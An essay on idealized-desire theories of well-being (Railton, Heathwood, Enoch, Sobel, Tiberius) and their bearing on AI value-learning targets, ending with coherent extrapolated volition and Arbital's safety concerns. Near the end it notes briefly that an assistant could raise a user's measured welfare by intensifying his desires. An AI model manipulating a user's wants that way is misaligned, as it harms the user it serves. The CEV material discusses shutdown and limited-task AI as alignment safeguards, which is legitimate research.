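Addiction looks like a counterexample, because acting on the want makes it stronger even when doing so is against the person's interests. A heavy drinker who wakes up shaking can stop the shaking with a drink, while the damage to his liver and marriage builds up over years. So he learns to want a drink in the morning, much as Lonnie learned to want 7-Up.

Railton says that our wants may at any time differ from our interests by any amount, and that the mechanism works less well when the bad results of neglecting an interest are indirect. He also points out that human motives evolved in conditions unlike the present ones. His example closest to addiction is sugar, which people eat more and more of even in societies that recognize it as a health hazard. He thinks that to explain this we need to know not only that people like the taste, but also how sugar affects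 their bodies and how its production and consumption grew together. He could explain addiction in the same way, by describing what rewards the want and what hides or delays the harm.

A theory that can explain both why wants move toward a person's interests and why they move away risks explaining any outcome, unless it specifies in advance when to expect each. Railton's remarks suggest that wants should improve when bad results follow soon and are easy to trace to their cause. This fits many addictions, in which the relief is immediate and the harm comes later. It fits less well with the alcoholic who knows exactly why he has lost his job and family but still wants to drink.

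Railton can still say what is good for this man, since that depends on what his idealized self would want for him and not on what the mechanism has taught him. The idealized self would have to treat the addiction as one of the man's circumstances. Sudden withdrawal can be dangerous, so it might advise him to cut down under a doctor's care.

People who have come to want little because they have had little present a different problem. Jon Elster, who made the term "adaptive preferences" familiar, illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Martha Nussbaum has written about women who put up with bad treatment because they have never thought of themselves as entitled to anything better. Railton's mechanism could produce preferences like these because, by his description, trial and error tends to preserve wants that a person can satisfy.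 For example, a girl whose parents refuse to send her to school is disappointed each time she asks, and eventually she stops wanting to go. She feels better, and the mechanism has worked as described, but she is no nearer to what is good for her.

Railton could reply that the girl's interests do not depend on what she ends up wanting, because her idealized self would know what school could do for her. He discusses a similar problem in groups. Because of their upbringing or limited experience, members of a group may not want what is in their interest, and so may not feel frustrated when society neglects it. He expects the neglect to show in other ways, such as alienation or low morale, perhaps well before anyone believes the society is unjust. If he is right, an observer has evidence about people's interests besides what they say they want.

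The wording of Railton's definition causes a difficulty here, because the girl's good depends on what her idealized self would want to want in the girl's actual circumstances. If there is no chance of school, longing for it will only make the girl unhappy, and her idealized self might prefer not to long for it. On a strict reading, school would then not be good for her. Railton could borrow Sidgwick's condition that the person judges the thing attainable, or he could have the idealized self compare being in the girl's place with and without a school to go to. Both repairs separate what it is good for her to want from what it would be good for her to have.

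Deprivation may also shape the idealized self. Railton's procedure gives a person knowledge and better reasoning about means, but it does not directly give them new ends. If someone was raised to disregard their own comfort, their idealized self may still give it little weight. Railton might doubt that many people would stay like this once they vividly understood other lives, but he seems committed to accepting the result for anyone who did. He warns against wishful thinking about people whose make-up requires "some not-very-appetizing things" for their flourishing. Anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to judge at least some lives by a standard that does not come from the psychology of the person living them.

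### A reforming definition

Someone could accept everything Railton says about Lonnie's interests and still ask whether clear fluids are good for him. G. E. Moore's open question argument starts from such questions. If "good for Lonnie" meant "in Lonnie's objective interest", the question should be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. It does not seem pointless, so the two expressions apparently differ in meaning.

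Railton agrees that nobody can close the question by proof. He offers a reforming definition of "good", which is a proposal to use the word more clearly while keeping what was useful about it, rather than a report of what people already mean. Zoologists did something like this when they defined "fish" to exclude whales. A reforming definition can be acceptable even if the question stays open, though Railton says such questions may be "more or less disturbing". How much this question should disturb us depends on how well the definition does two jobs.

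The reduction must still let the word "good" guide evaluation. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, that a person's good is linked to what motivates them and that fully informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. Railton relies on both. He observes that people usually begin to doubt whether something they want is good for them when they suspect that they know too little or have not thought clearly. They would worry less if they learned that, with full information, they would still want themselves to want it. If they learned the opposite, they would presumably feel that this counted against acting on the desire. In *Facts and Values*, Railton calls a conception of someone's good that could not engage them at all "intolerably alienated" (quoted in Fanciullo, *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*).

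Railton concedes that the adjustment of desire to belief may be "merely psychological" and that logic may not require it. According to Velleman, Brandt believed that finding out what is good by his definition would settle what to choose. On this view, a Harvard professor with an offer from Los Angeles, for instance, should ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. Railton's weaker claim is easier to defend, but it allows that the professor could know what his idealized self would want and be unmoved.

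The definition must also contribute to good empirical theories. Railton says that if readers find his empirical claims wholly unpersuasive, he expects them to find his definitions unpersuasive too. Few philosophers let their definitions depend on evidence in this way, and it is to his credit. But in a note on his moral theory he admits that his explanations are too general to distinguish it from close rivals, including one on which a person's good is reducible to pleasure. In the 7-Up example, Lonnie learns to drink it because it makes him feel better, which a hedonist would also expect. So Railton's evidence gives us some reason to believe in objective interests of some kind, but little reason to prefer his definition of them. The better argument for his definition is that it fits people who, after careful thought, want things for themselves other than pleasure.

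### From a person's good to moral rightness

In *Moral Realism*, Railton moves from what is good for individuals to what is morally right by replacing the individual's point of view with a social one. He proposes that what is morally right is what it would be rational to approve if everyone's interests counted equally and the information were full and vivid. These interests are therefore objective interests. His theory requires maximizing intrinsic non-moral good, but it differs from classical utilitarianism because Railton does not assume that happiness or any other single thing makes up that good. Unlike Harsanyi, he does not exclude antisocial interests.

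To add up the interests of different people, we have to compare them. Railton does this by asking whether it would matter more to me to have Adam's interest satisfied if I were Adam or Ben's interest satisfied if I were Ben. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite and similar answers, which he acknowledges is a strong assumption.

He then looks for feedback in society. When a social arrangement neglects the interests of some group, its members may become discontented, organize and press for change, as people did in rebellions against feudal estates and in campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. This pressure should push moral norms towards giving weight to more people's interests. He expects it to work best for rules against theft and aggression, which nearly everyone has reason to support, and worst for questions of social hierarchy, where some groups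 have much more power than others. He does not claim that history moves steadily in this direction. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, began late in history and lasted for centuries. He calls his own historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded".

Railton's account of a person's good does not depend on this second step. Defining Lonnie's objective interest does not require giving everyone's interests equal weight, comparing interests between people, or maximizing anything. Railton says that complete sceptics about morality could accept realism about non-moral good. Someone who cares nothing for justice can still be wrong about what to drink when he is dehydrated. Railton's theory of rightness, however, does depend on his account of a person's good, because it defines rightness in terms of people's objective interests. Even if that theory is true, a person may have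 no reason to do what is right, because Railton thinks that reasons depend on a person's ends.

### Later work on learning in infants and machines

In his later work, Railton returned to the idea that people can learn about value from experience without being able to explain what they have learned. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) draws on developmental psychology to argue that infants learn much about the social world before adults give them much explicit instruction. They form expectations, notice when these fail, and revise them. In their second year, they can infer what an adult is trying to do from a failed attempt, and will often help without being promised a reward. Railton asks whether artificial systems could become sensitive to ethical concerns through similar general-purpose learning. He thinks a system could model people's goals and give them weight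 in its decisions without having feelings like ours.

A helper can recognize what a person is trying to do without knowing whether it is in that person's interest. A toddler who saw Lonnie trying and failing to reach a glass of milk might hand it to him. To do better, a helper would need to know how Lonnie was likely to feel after drinking it, and perhaps something about dehydration. The infant studies that Railton describes are evidence that children learn about intentions, reliability and harm, but they do not show that the same learning would reveal what is good for a person over many years.

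Railton himself distinguished between wants and interests when asked about AI in the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020). He imagined a system that looks after an elderly person and detects a problem in one of their vital signs. The person does not want anyone to know, perhaps because they fear what the doctor will prescribe. Railton hoped that the system would consider whether this preference was in the person's best interest, and said that he would not want such systems to adopt people's preferences "wholesale". He acknowledged that the system might be wrong, and hoped that it could learn from its mistakes.

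## Views that do without an idealized self

Railton, Rawls and Brandt start from a person's desires and then correct them. Many philosophers think this correction is a mistake. Some hold that people's actual desires determine what is good for them, provided we count the right desires. Others hold that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people regardless of what any version of them would want. If either group is right, a value learner that estimates what the idealized self would want is estimating the wrong thing.

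### Counting only intrinsic desires

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, described a consensus among defenders of desire theories that the desires that matter are those a person would have with better information. He thought the best response to the serious criticisms of idealized accounts was to drop the idealization, because the reasons people gave for it were inadequate. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, says he reached a similar conclusion in a 2019 paper on subjectivism, the view that how well a life goes depends entirely on how far the person's favourable attitudes are satisfied. He argued that these need not be the attitudes of an idealized self.

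The usual reason for idealizing is that people want things that are bad for them. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, tries to show that a very simple theory of actual desires can explain this. His theory counts only intrinsic desires, and the person must still want the thing when they get it. Someone who wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when they no longer want it, has gained nothing. Each satisfied desire adds to welfare in proportion to its intensity, and each frustrated desire subtracts in the same way. If we divide a life into brief moments $t$, the person's welfare over the whole life is

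$$W = \sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_t} d_{i,t} - \sum_{j \in F_t} d_{j,t}\Big)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of intrinsic desires satisfied at moment $t$, $F_t$ is the set frustrated at that moment, and $d$ is the intensity of each desire.

Heathwood borrows an example in which a thirsty man wants to drink from a river he doesn't know is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness caused by drinking would frustrate other desires with a combined intensity of 20. If he drinks, the total is 5 − 20 = −15. If he goes thirsty, it is −5. So drinking is bad for him on the whole, and we can explain why without asking what he would want if he knew about the pollution. Heathwood holds that quenching his thirst is still good in itself. If the man were going to die before the illness began, he would be better off drinking, which seems right.

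This approach can handle most mistaken wants. The man who reaches for the petrol wants it only as a means, so drinking it satisfies no desire that counts. Lonnie may want milk for its own sake, but being ill will frustrate many of his other desires.

Heathwood's theory also implies that Rawls's grass-counter is doing well, and so is Fred Feldman's imagined terrorist, who wants nothing more than to see children suffer and gets his wish. Heathwood accepts both results. He says that we also judge lives by their virtue, dignity and achievement, and that these standards explain our low opinion of such lives. He adds that the terrorist's case outrages us partly because such a terrible person is thriving, and that we could not explain this part of our outrage if he were not thriving.

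Another difficulty is that someone who feels guilty about past crimes may want to be badly off, and may take a dull, exhausting job as punishment. Heathwood replies that the job frustrates many desires every day, and that the satisfied wish for punishment cannot outweigh them, since the person would then no longer be badly off. But suppose the frustrations come to −6 and the wish to have negative welfare has an intensity of 10. If the person's welfare is negative, the wish is satisfied and the total rises to +4, so the wish is not satisfied after all. Heathwood points out that someone who wants their desires to be more frustrated than satisfied raises a similar paradox, even without any theory of welfare. He does not try to solve either paradox.

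### Wanting something without knowing what it is like

Some intrinsic desires rest on ignorance of what the desired thing is like. Sidgwick compared the objects of many strong desires to Dead Sea apples, which turn to dust in the mouth, and he required a perfect forecast partly to exclude them. Heathwood doesn't need a forecast to exclude them, because on his view getting something does a person no good if they no longer want it when they get it.

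This answer does not work if the person never discovers the truth. Suppose Clara wants, for its own sake, to live by the teachings of a sage who made them up to win a bet. She never finds out, the teachings do her no harm, and she goes on wanting to follow them until she dies. But if she had known about the bet, she would have lost all interest.

Heathwood could ask whether Clara's real desire was to follow a sincere teacher. If so, it was frustrated all along, and we don't need an idealized self to explain what went wrong. But Clara may never have thought about sincerity, and hearing about the bet might simply have put her off. Then Heathwood's theory implies that following the teachings was good for her. Rawls and Harsanyi would say it was not if, with full information, she would have chosen another life. Railton's account is less clear, because Clara's idealized self has to advise her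 as she is, ignorant and content, and might want her to carry on. Heathwood could say that Clara's life lacked understanding but not welfare. This is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that being deceived was bad for Clara even though it frustrated none of her desires.

Some desires that people lack also seem relevant to their good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. An actual-desire theorist can reply that if she ate some, she would want the taste while tasting it, so eating it would add to her welfare. She would have this desire without becoming any more rational. The theory therefore lets us compare possible futures by the desires the person would actually have in each.

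A similar comparison may help with people who have learned to want little. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (Lemaire 2020) argues that subjectivists should not replace such people's attitudes with idealized ones, and can still explain why their well-being should not be limited to getting the little they want. The girl who stopped asking to go to school, for example, might have had many more desires, and satisfied more of them, if her parents had let her go. This seems the right kind of explanation, but a girl content with very little might have had as much satisfaction at home as at school, and the theory would then imply that staying home did not reduce her welfare.

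Heathwood himself thinks the theory is probably false, but for a different reason. In a case from Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train and hope that he will succeed in life. He does, but you never hear of him again, and it is hard to believe that his success made your life better. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* distinguishes desires by whose sake they are for. A parent may want a child to win a prize for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Heathwood's later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that attraction is what matters. If he is right, a value learner needs to know more than what people choose, because people often choose things that do not attract them.

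Each of these restrictions needs a justification. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) warns that attempts to deal with mistaken desires lead desire theories towards an ideal observer. He hopes to avoid this by distinguishing the central concerns that make people who they are from their more peripheral ones.

### Goods that do not depend on wants

Lin himself is not a subjectivist. He argues that nearly all existing subjectivist theories have implausible implications about newborn infants, who can be well or badly off but have few of the attitudes these theories require. He also thinks the same theory of welfare is true of every creature that has any welfare, so a theory that fails for newborns cannot be right for adults. Full-information accounts seem especially open to this argument. A newborn who knew all the relevant facts would be very unlike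 a newborn, and it is unclear what such a being would want for its actual self.

Lin is inclined to accept an objective list theory, on which several things are good for people and at least one of them does not depend essentially on the person's attitudes. Knowledge and friendship are common candidates. Desires can still matter, and Lin expects the correct list to include something like getting what one wants or achieving one's goals. An objective list easily explains Clara's case. If understanding is good for people, then building her life on a hoax was bad for Clara, whether or not she would have minded.

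Lin also appeals to the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfectly convincing simulation of reality. A person in the machine might have exactly the same experiences as someone with real friends and achievements, but many people think the life outside goes better. Lin takes this as a reason to reject hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, because it implies that two lives that feel the same are equally good. The machine does not by itself count against desire theories, since most people want real friends.

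The main difficulty for objective theories is alienation. If poetry is on the list of goods, it is good even for someone who is bored by it and would still be bored with full information. An objectivist can answer that many of the most plausible goods involve the person's own attitudes. Nobody can have a friend, for example, without caring about the friend. An objectivist could also require that a thing be both worthwhile and wanted, but then friendship would not be good for someone too depressed to want anything, even though such a person seems to need it badly.

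Objectivists can still learn from an idealized self. Someone who has known both solitude and close friendship, and who thinks clearly about them, is probably a better judge of their value than someone who has known only one. But this person can be wrong, as a good doctor can be wrong about a patient.

### Enoch's challenge

If an informed person's wants are only evidence of what is good, we have an obvious reason to prefer them to uninformed wants. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch argues that the reason is much less obvious if these wants are supposed to make things good.

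He asks us to consider a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to charge the battery, clean the mechanism, or read the dial in good light, because the time does not depend on the watch and these steps help the person find out what it is. If the watch's reading instead determined the time, then, in a passage that Sobel quotes, "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading", and nobody would have the same reason to repair the watch.

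Subjectivists who idealize are in a similar position. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* defines their view as the claim that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" the person would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealization procedure. On this view, those attitudes make the thing valuable, so better information cannot make the person's wants a more accurate guide to an independent fact about their good. Subjectivists therefore need a different reason to idealize from the one that worked for the watch.

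Defenders of idealization might say that idealized desires give more plausible verdicts than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that one could construct many theories to fit the same verdicts, and that fitting them is not enough to justify a theory. The philosopher David Lewis pointed instead to our ordinary practice of trying to imagine something more fully when we are unsure whether it would be good for us. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about an independent value.

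Enoch also argues that idealizing conflicts with what made subjectivism attractive. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that could engage that person. Enoch replies that this concern is about the actual person, so it supports counting actual desires. He thinks subjectivists start with actual desires, find that these give bad answers, and idealize to correct them.

Enoch makes an exception for people who propose to revise our idea of value. Railton's and Brandt's reforming definitions both do this, so the argument threatens the most prominent full-information accounts less than it first appears to. Railton might also say that his idealized self tracks the facts in the reduction basis, though nobody can yet identify those facts without referring to the idealized self.

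### Two replies

Sobel offers a reason to idealize that he thinks Enoch missed. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream you like best. They might ask you to cleanse your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time, vary the order, and run the test double-blind, all without any view about which flavour ought to win. These precautions do help you learn something that is already true, but only about how each flavour tastes to you. We can explain why they make sense without appealing to any fact about which flavour you should like.

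Sobel says that information does the same for desires in general. Someone misinformed about an option wants it "as it is falsely imagined to be", while someone with an accurate idea of it responds to the option itself. Subjectivists think that things are good for a person because the person wants them. This gives subjectivists a reason of their own to care whether the person wants the thing itself or only a mistaken idea of it.

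He also denies that idealizing must alienate people from their good. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because it might give the visitors new and alien desires. People also often feel alienated from some of their actual desires, such as compulsions. If we count every actual desire, as Enoch thinks subjectivists should do by default, we include the alienating ones.

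Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but Sobel still seems right that subjectivists can justify some idealization without giving up their view. His reason explains why Clara's desire is defective, which Heathwood's theory could not do. But it justifies requiring only that the person have an accurate idea of the options, not that they also be free of compulsions or give equal weight to every part of life. It is also a better explanation of why we might ignore a misinformed desire than of why we should count a desire the person has never had. Sobel himself says the justification weakens if the idealization cannot provide an accurate forecast, and he has doubted elsewhere that anyone could have such a forecast for every life open to them.

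In *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017), Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealization have both overlooked how different its purposes can be. In his view, subjectivism does require us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists think. His subjectivism connects a person's good with what the person values. People's values can be incomplete or conflict, so we may have to make them coherent before we can say what someone's point of view is. This kind of idealization helps us interpret the actual person, and Enoch would find it harder to call it ad hoc.

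However, coherence requires much less than full information. Clara's values, including her devotion to the sage, may have been perfectly coherent. A subjectivist can more easily justify an idealization that stops at coherence, but it gives up many of the corrections that made people want to idealize.

### Well-being as value fulfilment

Valerie Tiberius takes a middle position in *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* (2018). She holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that, over time, they fulfil values that are appropriate for them. Valuing something involves more than wanting it. A person who values music is drawn to it, responds to it emotionally, and considers it when planning their life, and these attitudes are fairly stable.

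People can have values that suit them badly. Suppose a lawyer values success at work and time with her children, but her idea of success leaves her exhausted and rarely at home. On Tiberius's view, she might do better to revise that idea, because she could then fulfil more of what she values with less misery. We can see this without imagining a version of her who knows everything. The improvement starts from values she already has, and she could recognize it as one.

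Tiberius's view is more demanding than Heathwood's, since it can count against a desire that the person satisfies and keeps. It is less demanding than Railton's, since the person needs only enough reflection to see which values fit their life. But people brought up to disregard their own comfort are a problem for Tiberius too. If their emotions, desires and judgments agree, and their values can be fulfilled together, she cannot easily explain why they should change.

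### What each view would have a learner estimate

These disagreements affect what a value learner's latent target should be. Suppose Walter, a retired clerk in his eighties, asks an AI assistant to plan his free afternoons. He likes playing patience on his computer for its own sake and has never tired of it. He has never played chess. His brother lives nearby and would like to be friends again, but Walter grew up in a family that placed little value on company, and he has no wish to visit him.

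Suppose the assistant has an excellent model of Walter's psychology. It predicts that he would get the most satisfaction over the rest of his life from playing patience, because he would find chess lessons frustrating for a long time. It also predicts that a fully informed Walter, who knew how it felt to play well, would want his actual self to take up chess despite the frustration. But even this Walter would not care about his brother.

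If the target is the satisfaction of Walter's actual intrinsic desires, the assistant should plan for patience. If it is what his idealized self would want for him, the assistant should suggest chess. If it is an independent good, and friendship is the most important one available to Walter, the assistant should encourage him to see his brother.

On an objective view, Walter's informed indifference is still evidence against the visit. Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent confident that renewing the friendship would be best for him, and that an informed Walter would be twice as likely to be indifferent if it were not best. By Bayes' rule, the odds fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, and the assistant's confidence falls to about 82 per cent. If his upbringing would have made him indifferent in either case, its confidence should fall even less. On a full-information account, the assistant does not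 weigh his indifference as evidence in this way. If the prediction about informed Walter is correct, seeing his brother is not good for him, except perhaps as a means to something else he would want.

Each target also has its own risk. The 90 per cent has to come from some view about what is good for people, and if that view is mistaken, the assistant could press Walter into a friendship that does nothing for him. The assistant can learn about Walter's actual desires by asking him and watching what he does, which seems safer. But Heathwood's theory counts the desires Walter will have when he gets things, and the assistant can influence those. It could raise $W$ by making him want patience more intensely, and the formula doesn't rule this out.

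In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target. They attribute four claims to the "preferentist" approach they oppose: that people act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximize expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should match that person's preferences, and that a system serving many people should combine theirs. They reject all four, partly because people form preferences from their values and reasons, which a ranking of options leaves out. For example, Walter might prefer playing patience to seeing his brother because he enjoys it, or because he is ashamed of an old quarrel. A reward function that records only the ranking treats these cases alike, though Walter needs different help in each.

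They also argue that some values may be incommensurable. Walter might be unable to rank a good game against a good friendship, yet not think them equally good. A reward function that gives each option a single number cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is greater than the other. Even an informed Walter might be unable to rank them. Rawls avoided the problem by assuming that his ideal chooser could compare any two plans.

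Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align AI systems with norms suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on these norms. The proposal concerns how an assistant should treat Walter, so it does not compete directly with theories of what is good for him. A norm of looking after the user's interests would still require some view of what those interests are, but other norms could rely less on such a view. If the role required the assistant to respect Walter's decisions about his own time, it could mention the chess lessons and his brother's invitation, and then leave him to his game.

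## Proposals to give AI systems extrapolated preferences as their target

Before an assistant can plan Walter's afternoons, someone has to decide what it should aim at. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel lists six possible targets for AI systems:

- Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do.
- Intentions: it does what the person means by those words.
- Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour suggests they prefer.
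- Informed preferences: it does what the person would want it to do if they were rational and informed.
- Interests: it does what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as individuals or a society define this.

Full-information accounts tie a person's interests to their informed preferences, but on an objective view the two can differ, as they did over Walter's brother.

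Some AI researchers have proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim to satisfy informed preferences. They usually call these extrapolated preferences, meaning those a person or group would have after a specified idealization. These are all-things-considered preferences about what the system should do, not only preferences about one's own welfare, so a system that satisfied them perfectly might still not do what is best for each person.

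### Why specify values indirectly

Nick Bostrom discusses this general approach, which he calls indirect normativity, in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of writing them down.

The main argument for giving an AI extrapolated preferences as its target is that any list of values is likely to leave something out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines human psychology as a utility function with 245 components, one for each human drive, though he does not think people really have utility functions. Someone who writes ten commandments for an AI captures at most ten of these drives, and those only roughly. A powerful AI might then keep people safe by taking away their liberty, because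 nobody had put liberty on the list.

A list also fixes the values of the people who write it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. We may be making mistakes that our descendants will find just as bad.

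According to Arbital, programmers cannot just tell an AI to do what is right and leave it to find out what that is, because they have to give it a question it can compute, and "right" is only a word. What people would want if they knew more is supposed to be a question it can compute.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called his proposal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B.

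The AI needs an idealization procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a dynamic, to get from Fred's decision to his volition. The procedure takes what the AI knows about Fred, perhaps including a complete readout of his brain, and what it knows about the world, and produces a conclusion about what Fred would want.

*Knew more* covers the case of the boxes. *Thought faster* covers thinking both longer and smarter. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear if they thought about it for another week.

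Yudkowsky's condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" changes a person's motives as well as their beliefs. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and that this hope would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

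*Had grown up farther together* means that the AI should model people as influencing one another, not as each reaching decisions alone.

These conditions are much stronger than Railton's. They also conflict with Brandt's ban on swaying the patient, since Yudkowsky wants the AI to include social forces that make people nicer. He says the AI might judge some other social influences not worth extrapolating, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk television show. Brandt would have asked who decides which influences to leave out. Yudkowsky answers that the person does, because the dynamic should count only the desires that the person would want counted.

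Yudkowsky uses three measures, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how far an AI can trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is high when the AI cannot predict what the person would want. For example, it may be able to say only that there is a 30 per cent chance that they will want a banana tomorrow.
- Muddle is high when the person's wants conflict. Someone who would refuse a banana if they had one, and complain if they did not, is muddled about bananas.
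- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the actual person. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

Fred's volition for box B is at a short distance, and his volition to spare Steve is at a medium distance. Yudkowsky also imagines asking Fred, now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to write the code for a benevolent AI. Fred would need years of study before he could answer, and different courses of study would probably lead him to different answers. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a forager, who wants to succeed in hunting and become chief, with a computer scientist, who wants to know how a simulated grid of cells will develop. If the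 forager studied until he cared about the grid, he would seem to have acquired a new desire rather than discovered an old one. We could detect this change by measuring distance, but that would not determine whether the new desire belongs in the forager's volition.

Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky would let an AI go further, but only if it were far better than people at predicting what the friend would come to think.

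### Combining many people's volitions

CEV was a proposal for humanity as a whole, so the AI must also combine the extrapolated volitions of billions of people. Yudkowsky says these cohere where many strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might prevail over a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent.

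In the original version, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When spread and muddle are too great, the AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

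Within two days Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the rules for balancing agreement against disagreement. He decided that they might suit a world for people to live in, but could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He wanted CEV to be an "initial dynamic", which works out what people would want in its place. They might prefer a different procedure for extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or no such AI at all. Programmers would therefore not have to get everything right the first time, but their procedure would still have to be good enough to identify an improvement. Yudkowsky admits that different starting points might lead to different results.

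Where people's volitions do not cohere, Arbital proposes that the AI should not intervene. It should stop a runaway AI from killing people if nearly everyone would want that, and let people choose their own pizza toppings if they would disagree about them. If an algorithm found no agreement even about the killing, Arbital would conclude that the algorithm was faulty. That is probably right, but the programmers could reach this conclusion only because they already had a view about what people want.

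More troublingly, people might agree on something terrible. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI at all, noting that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Extrapolation reformed Fred, but it might not reform them. Arbital considers a case in which 90 per cent of humanity, even after extrapolation, would want to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting extrapolated versions of the project's contributors vote once on whether to accept the result. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the procedure without the parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would disregard everyone else if given unchecked power. If they rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. Like Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, this proposal adds a moral standard to the account of what informed people want.

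Even a small minority could cause trouble, depending on how the volitions bargain. Arbital discusses a parliamentary model, suggested by Bostrom, in which delegates vote and can spend more of their limited influence on what matters most to them. The delegates need to know what will happen if they fail to agree, and in Bostrom's original version a lottery would then make one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a danger in this. Suppose that 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, that this hell has a value of −100 for its victims, and that the heaven the others would create has a value of 1. For one of the others, the expected value of the lottery is

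$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

A world worth nothing would be slightly better than this, so the 1 per cent could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. In a signed note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts that this is reason enough not to use the lottery.

The Arbital article proposes extrapolating the volitions of all living humans, partly because this is a simple group that people could agree on before anyone knows the result. A critic replies in a comment below the article that a rich person might propose weighting people by their influence, and others might want to include the dead, future generations or other creatures. The critic sees no reason why everyone should settle on one of these. Including all living humans may still be a good compromise, but the extrapolation cannot justify it, because it cannot begin until the group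 has been chosen.

### Yudkowsky's later verdict

Yudkowsky no longer recommends CEV for a first attempt at a very powerful AI. Arbital describes it as an ideal for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a complicated target, and perhaps as a goal for their second AI. On this view, the first should be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job for its operators, and that job should get humanity out of immediate danger.

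Arbital gives several reasons why coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be a difficult target for an AI system. A CEV system would act on its own without a fixed end point, which makes it harder to keep safe than a system with a limited task. Its goal refers to itself, since the system must work out how people would want it to work out what they want. What it means to "know more" is also complicated and may depend on values, so builders might first need an AI that understands what people mean by their instructions. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky adds that CEV "probably wasn't a good move" for humans of present intelligence to attempt.

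In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) counted coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) among the candidates for a first-best solution. But he thought it might be so hard to implement that researchers should also look for easier, less ideal solutions.

Builders would also have to decide whether to look at the result before acting on it. If the Greeks had inspected their extrapolated volition, they might have been horrified by the lack of glorious deaths and overruled it. Without looking, they could have missed a fatal programming error. Arbital suggests letting one person inspect the result and answer only yes or no. This limits what the programmers can change, but that person could still wrongly reject the result, as the Greeks might have.

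### Personal CEV

The single-person version of CEV is closest to the philosophical accounts. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) trace the idea of idealized preferences from Sidgwick through Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton, and argue that an AI may have to work out individuals' volitions, at least partly, before it can work out humanity's. If so, objections to ideal-advisor accounts might also threaten CEV.

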